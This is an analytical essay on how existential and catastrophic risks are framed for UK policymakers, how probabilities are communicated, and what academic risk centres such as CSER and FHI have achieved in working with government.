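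In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk planning, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at very roughly one in six. He argued that such a catastrophe would harm all future citizens as well as present ones. AI accounts for most of that figure, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000. Without AI, the remaining estimates combine to about 9%, and more than half of that comes from "unforeseen" and "other" human causes, for which no department could write a specific plan.

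The extinction framing best supports funding for work on AI and engineered pathogens, where Ord thinks most of the danger lies. It gives less reason to prepare for a disaster that kills millions without ending civilisation. It also relies on ministers acting for people who can't vote. Ord warned that his figures were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ, but this warning is in an annex, while the one-in-six figure is in the one-page summary.

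A few months later, Ord helped present much the same proposal differently in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report began with how Britain rebuilt itself after 1945. It compared the cost of its proposals with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost in 2020, and called the proposals an "insurance policy". The one-in-six estimate was now in a box of definitions instead of the summary. Many of the recommendations had a price that officials could put into a spending review, such as £3 million for a prize to develop tests that can detect any pathogen in a patient's sample. Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians endorsed the report.

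The resilience framing suits measures that are fairly inexpensive and produce something visible. Ord and colleagues left climate change and nuclear weapons out of their detailed recommendations because both already received more attention. The insurance comparison fits existential risk badly because insurance pays out after a loss, and extinction would leave no one to receive the payment. The argument also depended on a recent disaster. Ord and colleagues compared the public's willingness to act after Covid-19 to an immune response, which fades.

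Avin and colleagues gave the same Lords committee a version of the resilience argument based on weaknesses in society. They point out that an earthquake is only a risk if people have built things it can knock down. On this basis, a minister can fund a stronger power grid without accepting any estimate of extinction risk. They also argue that global injustice makes catastrophes more likely and harder to address. That may well be right, but it is much harder for a department to turn into a specific budget item.

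Rumtin Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* adapts an approach that emergency planners already use for ordinary disasters. It separates "overarching" policies, which deal with global catastrophes as a group (a shared warning system, for example), from "cross-cutting" ones, which deal with something that several catastrophes affect, such as food or health care. His companion article, *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), adds that different threats have common drivers, including geopolitical competition and technological progress.

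The all-hazards framing makes it easier to fund central planning teams and capabilities with several uses, because people concerned about different hazards can back the same measure. But Sepasspour's cross-cutting policies cover ten areas, from foreign policy to society and culture, so nearly every department has some of the work, but none is clearly responsible for the whole. Measures that address a single hazard, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, can also be overlooked in a broad programme.

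Hallett framed preparedness as a matter of national security, writing that the state should prepare for emergencies like Covid-19 in much the same way as it prepares for a hostile state. This framing is attractive because governments pay for armed forces every year without needing a recent invasion to justify them. But security officials tend to keep their work secret, and secrecy had already stopped local planners from learning what the 2016 pandemic exercises had found.

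Framing extreme risks in national terms may also harm the rest of the world. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, called for a security policy that protects humankind instead of a single state, and warned that thinking in terms of national security could make existential threats worse. In an arms race, for example, each country builds weapons to protect itself, and together they increase the danger to everyone.

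### Do the messages work?

Researchers have tested a few messages about existential risk on the public. In studies reported in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. People wanted to prevent extinction, but most thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% dead to everybody dead. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. An argument based on future generations therefore seems to need some explanation before it persuades people, and a minister may not have time to hear that explanation.

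Information about physical consequences can change opinions too. In 2023 Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk showed 3,000 British and American people fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Half had also seen graphics about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war. In that group, support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain.

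Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. In three experiments with 10,800 people, messages about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about individual concern but little evidence about ministers, who have a fixed budget and limited time and may have to choose which risks to address.

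All three studies measured what members of the public said shortly after reading something. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues ran experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in 2018 that the politicians' choices about risk also depended strongly on how the options were framed. This suggests that how extreme risks are presented affects ministers, but the evidence is too thin to show which presentation would lead them to spend money, or to spend it well.

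### What does "unlikely" mean?

The evidence on how to express a probability is much better. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In a 24-country study reported in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers consistently took the IPCC's standard phrases for probability to mean values closer to 50% than the climate scientists intended. Readers therefore overestimated the probability of events that the scientists called "very unlikely". Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

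Readers understand probability phrases better when the numerical range appears in the same sentence. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' standard probability phrases. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without any numbers, and 66% of the time when the sentence gave the range in brackets. Letting readers click through to a table of definitions, or hover over the phrase to see its range, made little difference. A glossary at the back of a ministerial briefing will probably do little either.

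Some officials worry that numbers make decision makers overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in 2017. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more eager to gather more information than those given probabilities in words. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse. This supports giving numbers to ministers, provided that the people who produce the numbers have some training.

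British intelligence analysts use a standard scale called the probability yardstick.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The yardstick only helps readers who know that the writer is using it. Hallett cites a 2021 government review of security and foreign policy that called another novel pandemic a "realistic possibility". An intelligence analyst would read that as 40–50%, while most people would probably think it meant that nobody could rule a pandemic out. Other organisations also define the same words differently. American agencies use "unlikely" for 20–45%, so they would call a 40% chance "unlikely" when British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". The IPCC uses "unlikely"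 for anything up to 33%.

The scale works poorly for extreme risks because almost all of them fall into its lowest category. Ord's estimates for an engineered pandemic (1 in 30) and an asteroid (1 in a million) differ by a factor of more than 30,000, but both are a "remote chance". His total of one in six is "highly unlikely", which does not convey that he considers the danger among the most urgent in the world. Analysts could add finer categories below 5%, but plain numbers would be simpler.

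Numbers can mislead as well. Stefania Pighin and colleagues showed in 2011 that many people judge a risk of "1 in 200" to be larger than one of "5 in 1,000". Risks of 1 in 30 and 1 in 10,000 are also hard to compare at a glance, because the larger number stands for the smaller risk. Writing both with the same denominator, as 333 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, makes the difference clear.

The choice of period, which also affects scores in the national register, probably matters more. Ord's one in six would come to about 0.9% over a five-year Parliament if the risk were spread evenly over the century. In a 1978 study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, people who were told the risk of a car accident over a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts than people who were told the risk for a single trip. A fair briefing would give the risk over both the century and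 the Parliament, and explain that it is unlikely to be spread evenly, since most of Ord's estimate comes from technologies that are still developing.

### The "black swan" excuse

In a 2007 book, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an unprecedented event that nobody could reasonably foresee. Several departments applied it to Covid-19, but both Taleb and Hallett rejected the label. Taleb had co-written a warning about the new virus in January 2020.

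Calling an event unprecedented can excuse a failure to prepare, because almost any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail. A more useful test is whether officials could have foreseen the event in enough detail to prepare differently. A prediction that something terrible will happen eventually is too vague to help a planner. Nobody could have predicted that a particular coronavirus would appear in Wuhan in December 2019, but "a new respiratory disease, other than influenza, that spreads around the world" would have been enough to justify planning for mass testing and quarantine.

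By the same test, the discarded Novichok that killed Dawn Sturgess was not a black swan either, because a health official had listed the possibility months earlier. If officials had called her death unforeseeable, nobody would have had to examine why they had not warned the public.

David Alexander and Bruce Mann, the Inquiry's experts on risk management, said that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form, which leaves a few that are not. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the Inquiry that no amount of planning would ensure that a government always responds well. These are good reasons to have flexible capabilities, but they would excuse a government for being surprised only if its officials had looked for the risk and missed it.

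### Who decides which risks are worth taking?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to how the field as a whole presents these risks. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Ord's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the most influential work rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will produce beings better than present humans, the belief that we should maximise total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future often matter most.

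These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under it, a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology counts as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, when it includes other outcomes. They add that such numbers make personal judgements seem scientifically authoritative.

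Cremer and Kemp are equally worried about who gives the advice. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it. They name the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a channel from this small group into the British government. They think the group's values shape its advice, and point out that *Future Proof* recommends research to make advanced AI safe but does not recommend delaying or stopping its development.

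Ord's evidence to the Lords gives this complaint some support. He wanted the official in charge of extreme risks to have significant independence from politics. He also said that philanthropists might provide about £5 million and that about 20 experts from the field were interested in working in the new bodies. Hallett also wanted an independent body, and independence could protect an adviser from ministers who would rather not hear bad news. But if the same small community supplied the argument, the staff and part of the money, ministers would have little chance of hearing a different view.

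Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They also want the field to include people from more varied backgrounds and to put its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem does not support such broad conclusions. The forecasting tournament provides more direct but mixed evidence, since combining forecasts improved accuracy but the public did badly.

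The case for public involvement is stronger on values than on probabilities. A citizens' assembly has no special insight into how likely an engineered pandemic is, but its members are entitled to a view on how much freedom or growth to give up to prevent one. Even researchers at Kemp's centre who work closely with government partly agree; Avin and colleagues told the Lords that policies on extreme risk need legitimate support from across society.

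Defenders of the field can reply that much of its practical advice, such as making power grids more resilient, does not depend on techno-utopian values. Almost every moral view treats extinction as terrible, as Cremer and Kemp largely accept, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support prevention without counting distant generations. The complaint about AI is also dated, because since 2023 many people worried about existential risk have called for a pause in developing the most powerful models.

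### Survival as a security matter

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments might respond to a warning of extinction with a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use a crisis to seize emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. During the Cold War, the threat of nuclear attack helped to justify giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which countries whose leaders had more emergency powers suffered more deaths, after allowing for the size of the disaster. That link may not be causal, since countries with weak institutions might both grant such powers and respond badly to disasters.

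Cremer and Kemp's most striking example is Bostrom's 2019 paper, "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". It considers a future in which some invention lets almost anyone cause mass destruction, and suggests that constant surveillance of everyone might be the only protection. Cremer and Kemp object to treating this as just a thought experiment about an extreme case, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and promoted it widely.

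Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, develop the criticism in response to Sears. They draw on the theory of "securitisation", which holds that leaders who persuade people that something threatens their survival can take the issue out of ordinary politics and justify exceptional measures. Sears hoped to use that power for the good of humanity. Hobson and Corry ask who would speak for humanity, since powerful states have often used violence in humanity's name and excluded some people from it. A global security policy might serve the countries that already dominate.

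They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat, such as an army at the border, is direct and close, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm. There are always more such conditions to control, so a government that treats risks as threats may never find a reason to give up its exceptional powers. This seems most worrying for AI and biotechnology, where the conditions include what people know and publish.

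Hobson and Corry accept that a security framing may improve preparedness, which matters because a lack of preparation can also lead to exceptional measures. In March 2020 the British government had no adequate system for mass testing and tracing, and it ordered most people to stay at home, which Hallett calls previously unimaginable. Better plans might have allowed milder restrictions. However, South Korea's successful tracing relied on phone and bank card records that many British people would not want officials to see.

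Parliament can limit the danger by setting the rules for emergency powers before anyone is frightened. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. But ministers imposed the 2020 lockdown in England under an older public health law, and the House of Commons did not debate the regulations until six weeks later.

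## What has cooperation between academic centres and government agencies achieved?

Cremer and Kemp fear that a small group of academics has too much influence over how governments think about extreme risks. The extent of that influence depends on what officials have done with the academics' advice. A proposal followed by a similar policy is weak evidence of influence, because officials may have had the idea already or heard it from several people. The evidence is stronger when a government commissions the work and uses it, or credits the person whose idea it adopted. By that test, academics have changed how British officials assess some risks, but have had much less effect on how government is organised.

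The best example is the work of independent scientists outside the existential-risk centres, who began writing worst-case scenarios for space weather in 2010. They gave officials numbers to use in the national risk assessment and kept revising them. Most other cooperation has produced results that are harder to use, such as general advice, a list of research questions or a panel discussion.

### The Blackett Review

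In a Blackett review, a panel of outside experts answers a scientific question for the government. In the autumn of 2010, a few months after volcanic ash had closed much of Europe's airspace, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned one on rare disasters. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) describes the review's subject as "black swan events". The 13 panel members included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Willy Aspinall, whose work on Montserrat had used Cooke's method of weighting experts.

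The Government Office for Science published the resulting *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* in January 2012. The panel thought that a wide enough range of experts could identify most rare risks, but warned that people often dismiss an idea because their own profession considers it improbable. It suggested mixing disciplines and using "red teams", groups that look for weaknesses in a plan. It made 11 recommendations, seven for all departments and four for the Cabinet Office. There is some evidence of what followed for five of them.

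| What the panel recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Outside experts should scrutinise the national risk assessment more closely | Expert panels with independent chairs now challenge departments' work |
| Departments should keep databases of experts | The Government Office for Science helps departments find experts and keeps its own lists for emergencies |
| Planners should consider linked risks | Vallance still saw this as a gap in 2019, and the 2026 register has eight linked scenarios |
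| Officials should use probabilistic analysis where it is available | They had done so "to some extent" by 2020 |
| Departments should consider other ways of assessing risks | The panel's main alternative proved too complicated |

The last two judgements come from John Beddington, chief scientific adviser at the time of the review, who gave evidence to the Lords committee on risk planning in December 2020. He was probably referring to a scheme by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which the panel had described as an alternative to the matrix. Renn uses nine indicators, including how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible, and sorts risks into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology. A "Medusa", for example, is unlikely and does little damage but frightens people. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Beddington found it hard to see how officials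 could usefully adopt the scheme. He also said his office had begun a list of rare, high-impact events "in an ad hoc way", and that he would welcome something more comprehensive.

None of the recommendations had a deadline, and some would be hard to check. For example, the panel told departments to "continue to ensure" the best balance of resources between rare risks and other risks, which any department could claim to be doing already.

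The panel also shares the credit with MPs for the most important change, the greater use of outside experts. In March 2011 a House of Commons committee reported that Beddington was not directly involved in the national risk assessment. In a debate that September, four months before the Blackett Review came out, the minister Francis Maude answered the MPs by promising that an independent scientific group would be ready to advise on the 2012 assessment (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011).

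Better access to experts did not prevent the mistakes that Covid-19 exposed. The health department still based its scenario for a new disease on SARS alone, despite its advisers' warning. The Government Office for Science could not have overruled the department. Wainwright (2023), then the Office's director, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Office comments on the method of the risk assessment but has no formal role in assessing the content. Each department's chief scientific adviser reviews its entries.

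### A chapter in the chief scientific adviser's report

Beddington's successor, Mark Walport, discussed innovation and risk in his 2014 annual report. One of its 12 chapters, by Beckstead and Ord, covered existential risk from new technologies, which put the subject in an official publication years before most politicians had heard of it.

The chapter described a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would exist by 2050, and an 8% chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad". But only 29 had replied, and Beckstead and Ord warned against taking their figures at face value, since being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They also described a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading researchers who doubted that people would lose control of AI on a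 large scale. They concluded that nobody could rule out the risk and that the government should include it in its horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new threats and opportunities.

In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government promised to assess the long-term risks of AI. This fits the advice, but it came seven years later, after many other people had said the same thing. The 2014 volume also carried a notice that its contributors' views were not the policy of any government. Walport does not seem to have become an advocate for work on existential risk. When he gave evidence alongside Beddington in 2020, he said that how much attention to give very extreme events, such as a large asteroid impact, was "a broadly political question".

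### How does horizon scanning work?

Existential-risk researchers have also run horizon scans with officials. CSER's scans of bioengineering follow a procedure that the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland had used for years to find emerging threats to wildlife. It is a form of Delphi, with a discussion in the middle:

1. **Submission.** Each participant consults colleagues and submits a few issues that are new, little known and potentially important.
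2. **Anonymous scoring.** Everyone scores the full list in private, often from 1 to 1,000. The organisers turn each person's scores into a ranking. Otherwise, somebody who used the whole scale would have about ten times as much influence as somebody who kept between 450 and 550.
3. **Discussion.** The group meets to discuss the highest-ranked issues. Usually somebody other than the proposer has looked into each one, and can report that it is old news or technically impossible.
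4. **Rescoring.** Everyone scores the remaining issues again in private, and the top 15 or 20 form the published list.

The discussion matters because, in a new field, perhaps only one person in the room knows why an issue is important.

In CSER's first bioengineering scan, published in 2017, British and American participants reduced 70 issues to 20. A second list of 20, published in 2020 by a larger and more international group of 38, included malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain. The participants were mostly researchers, though some had worked on policy. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* names one contributor, Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had worked on projects at the UN Biological Weapons Convention. She later joined CSER's staff.

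British officials took a more direct part in "80 questions for UK biological security", published in 2021. It aimed to list the research questions that mattered most for policy, in support of the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy. Forty-one experts from universities, industry and government consulted 168 others and proposed 450 questions. They voted on these, and 35 people then cut the list to 80 at a one-day workshop. The authors included Nicola Spence, the chief plant health officer at Defra, and John Walker, who had long worked on arms control at the Foreign Office. The officials' involvement probably made the questions more relevant to policy, but it may also have discouraged questions that would embarrass a department.

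There is some evidence that scans of this kind find real issues. In 2019 Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 issues from their first conservation scan, ten years earlier. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. This is a respectable record, but they were judging their own list, and nobody knows how many important issues they had missed. A scan also gives no probabilities, so officials cannot use it to work out how much to spend on an issue. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 80 questions the government has since funded or answered.

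### Panels and workshops

The meeting at which officials described the Salisbury clean-up was a smaller example of cooperation. CSER organised it for the June 2019 conference of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which connects researchers with officials. The speakers included Luke Kemp of CSER and officials from the Government Office for Science and Defra. The speaker from the Government Office for Science said that departments' differing timetables and priorities made it hard to think about risks as a system.

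The two published accounts of the panel differ on whether Dstl took part. Parrish places one speaker, Dudley Hewlett, at Defra, while CSER's *Audio of CSaP panel event* (2019) places him at Dstl. According to CSaP's *Dr Dudley Hewlett*, he works at Dstl and used to be Defra's head of science for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, which explains the discrepancy. CSER's advance programme also lists Dstl as his employer, so he was almost certainly working there by the time of the panel.

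Neither account mentions any decision or follow-up. People who meet at such events may call each other in the next emergency, which would be useful but would leave no public record.

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction, sponsored a larger meeting on 17 and 21 December 2021. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) reports that about 85 people attended online and discussed methods for anticipating events such as pandemics, natural disasters and sudden technological change. Theodore Plasse, who ran the agency's analysis and plans division, wanted to extend its forecasting work beyond weapons of mass destruction.

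The workshop's organisers published a summary of what people had said, with no agreed findings for the agency to accept or reject. By contrast, JASON's earlier study for the Pentagon concluded that there was no evidence that academics were better or worse at this work than others. Leaving out agreed findings makes it easier for people to speak freely, but it also makes it nearly impossible to tell later whether the agency did anything differently.

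### Work for the United Nations

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, have worked together on standard definitions of hazards since before 2020. In 2023 they published a briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. To inform the note, they commissioned *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a basic introduction to the subject by two CSER researchers, which came out two years after the note.

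The work had a documented but modest influence. Two international bodies requested it and used it to prepare their own guidance, but countries are not obliged to act on a briefing note.

The introduction also shows why many governments might hesitate to rely on the field. Sundaram and Mani found 455 publications on "existential risk" in a large database of academic literature, and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Nearly two-thirds of the recent work came from authors in the United States and Britain, and 1.1% from authors in Africa. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on these risks. Their search covered only English-language academic literature, so the real imbalance may be smaller. Even so, a UN agency will find it hard to persuade its members to act on a global danger if its advice comes mostly from two countries.

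### What happened to "three lines of defence"?

The academic proposal with the clearest paper trail is one for reorganising government. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) borrows a structure that banks and other companies use. The people who run a business manage its risks from day to day, a separate risk office oversees them, and independent auditors check both.

In Ord's version, eight small units inside departments would manage particular risks, including AI, engineered diseases and failure of the electricity grid. A chief risk officer, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account, would oversee the units. A National Extreme Risks Institute, with 13 staff and legal independence, would audit the system from outside government. Researchers at Oxford and CSER helped to estimate the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half of it for a fund to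 pay for the chief risk officer's first changes.

In December 2021 the Lords committee, which had received a version of Ord's proposal as evidence, recommended a government chief risk officer at the head of an Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The office would set standards and audit the country's preparations, combining the jobs Ord had given to the risk officer and the institute. The recommendation closely resembles Ord's proposal, but companies had employed chief risk officers for years, and the committee could easily have reached the same idea without him.

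The following March, according to UK Parliament's *Cabinet Office commits to implementation of change in risk assessment* (2022), the government accepted most of the committee's recommendations in full or in principle. In December 2022 it announced a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office. This made one official more clearly responsible for resilience, but the post lacked the independence that Ord and the committee had wanted. In 2024 Hallett was still asking for an independent statutory body.

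The government did create a body much like one of Ord's eight units. It started with a £100 million taskforce and in 2023 set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Ord had imagined an AI unit of two to six civil servants. The release of ChatGPT and the alarm that followed explain the institute's timing and size far better than his paper does, though the paper may have helped some officials work out what they wanted.

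### A longer view of risk

In 2020 Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who were affiliated with CSER, interviewed 12 civil servants about the national risk assessment. Hilton drew on these interviews in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee, where he criticised the assessment, including its short time horizon. Resilience First (2021), a business group, noted that the new public register still judged whether a scenario would happen in the next year, so emerging risks might not get the attention they deserved.

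By 2023 officials were looking five years ahead when they assessed accidents and natural hazards, and they had taken slow-moving risks off the main register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for an assessment of those risks covering the next 15 to 25 years. The government published its first analysis of chronic risks in July 2025.

Officials lengthened the period over which they assess risks, though by less than the critics wanted, and they still leave out the least likely risks. Hilton and Baylon's proposal was not the only reason for the change, because the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office in 2021 and Covid-19 had made its faults obvious. Their proposal was also much easier to adopt than Ord's, since officials only had to revise a set of instructions, whereas Ord's required ministers to create an independent auditor that could embarrass them.

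### Who gets the credit?

Academics often have an incentive to claim influence because their funders want results, while governments have an incentive to deny it. In its reply to the Lords committee, the UK Government said it had already identified many of the proposed improvements through its own reviews and other reports. This may be true, although officials rarely acknowledge that an idea came first from outside government.

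A few cases are clearer. In September 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord by name in a speech to the United Nations. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) called this "heartening" in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, a CSER submission to the Cabinet Office. The quotation shows that somebody in Downing Street knew Ord's book, but it is little evidence of an effect on policy. Johnson was arguing for action on climate change, and Ord puts the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

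On the same day, the National AI Strategy stated that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Maas and colleagues welcomed the strategy's support for government monitoring of AI, which they said had been a key theme of CSER's work. Their description of CSER's work is fair, but it does not show that the officials who wrote the strategy had used that work.

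The group's firmer claim is that researchers in Cambridge had proposed an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, and that one now existed. The path from paper to institution is easy to trace here. All-party groups are informal, however, and any interested MPs and peers can start one. They can hold meetings and publish reports, but they can't make a department spend money.

Personal connections make influence more likely and harder to judge. Two of the 12 members at the Lords committee's hearing with Beddington and Walport had links to this work. Martin Rees, the astronomer, co-founded CSER, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, co-wrote "80 questions". Their knowledge surely improved the committee's questions, and Rees pressed Beddington on what had become of the Blackett recommendations. But when CSER researchers told that committee what to recommend, one of its members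 was their colleague. This partly supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a small circle, although the government's failure to create an independent office suggests that the circle's power is limited.

### Secrecy

Outside experts can't correct an assessment they are not allowed to see. In 2009 British officials removed the risk of natural hazards disrupting aviation from the national risk assessment, and the next year an ash cloud from Iceland disrupted flights. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons committee, was certain that earth scientists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had seen the change. He was speaking with hindsight, but geologists already knew that Icelandic volcanoes could erupt in this way.

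Security clearance solves only part of the problem. One academic who gave evidence to Miller's committee about cyber attacks did not want to be cleared. He may have worried about losing the freedom to publish, a difficulty that outside evaluators in AI companies also face. Secrecy can also prevent officials from seeking outside help in an emergency. Parrish reports that after the Salisbury poisoning, officials did not think it appropriate to ask their usual outside networks for advice on decontamination.

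The case for secrecy is much weaker for natural hazards, because there is no attacker who could use the information. Walport told the Lords that the classified material was mainly about deliberate threats. The committee wanted the government to publish the less sensitive version of the assessment unless that would directly endanger national security. This would let academics check most of the entries on disease, weather and accidents without a security clearance. Entries on engineered pathogens would still be difficult, because a scenario detailed enough for experts to test might also help an attacker.

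### Who pays for the advice?

The contributors to the 2014 report worked without pay. That is normal for a short chapter, but an academic who spends months advising a government has to neglect teaching or research. During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE's organisers began paying universities for the time of the experts they used most. Where the government does not pay, advice will tend to come from centres with rich donors.

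For example, CSER held a workshop with the German government. The German side paid for the event and its own participants' travel, and a software engineer, Paul Crowley, paid for the CSER academics' flights and accommodation. CSER said the workshop could not have taken place without him. There is no sign that he influenced what anyone said, but his gift affected which academics a foreign ministry heard from.

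Government money has its own drawbacks. The departments that commissioned the Blackett Review were responsible for much of what it examined, and the American defence agency's staff helped refine the topics of the workshop it sponsored. A sponsor needs some say, or it may pay for research that doesn't address its questions. But experts may then suggest improvements to the existing method without asking whether officials should be using it. The Blackett panel did challenge its sponsors by proposing an alternative to the matrix, but most of its recommendations were for departments to do more of what they already did, or to do it better.

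### People who move and centres that close

Moving people between universities and government probably transfers more knowledge than a report does. Departmental chief scientific advisers usually come from universities or industry for a fixed term. Angela McLean, a professor at Oxford, advised the Ministry of Defence from 2019 and became the government's chief scientific adviser in 2023. Hewlett worked for five government bodies before joining Dstl, and he has regular contact with academics as a policy fellow at CSaP.

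Fixed terms for chief scientific advisers bring in new ideas but make it harder to finish acting on old ones. Five people held the government post between 2008 and April 2023, including Chris Whitty on an interim basis. When the Lords asked Beddington what had happened to the Blackett recommendations, he relied partly on evidence from a serving official, because he had left in 2013. His successor, Walport, called himself "yesterday's man" too. A public table of the 11 recommendations, with a named official for each, would have cost almost nothing and given the Lords their answer.

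Academic centres can be less permanent than the departments they advise. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord wrote his proposal, opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. According to its final statement, the university's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The dispute was unrelated to the quality of its advice to government. Its AI governance researchers had left in 2021 to form a separate organisation, and others found posts elsewhere, so much of the expertise survived. But officials could no longer find it in one place, and the proposed national institute, which might have employed some of these researchers, did not exist.

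A government can protect itself by keeping track of individual experts instead of relying on centres. According to Wainwright, SAGE's organisers keep lists of experts for the risks in the national assessment and routinely check their contact details and research interests. For the more serious risks, they also ask scientists in advance which questions ministers will need answered in the first, most uncertain days of an emergency. About five civil servants did this along with the rest of the Government Office for Science's resilience work.
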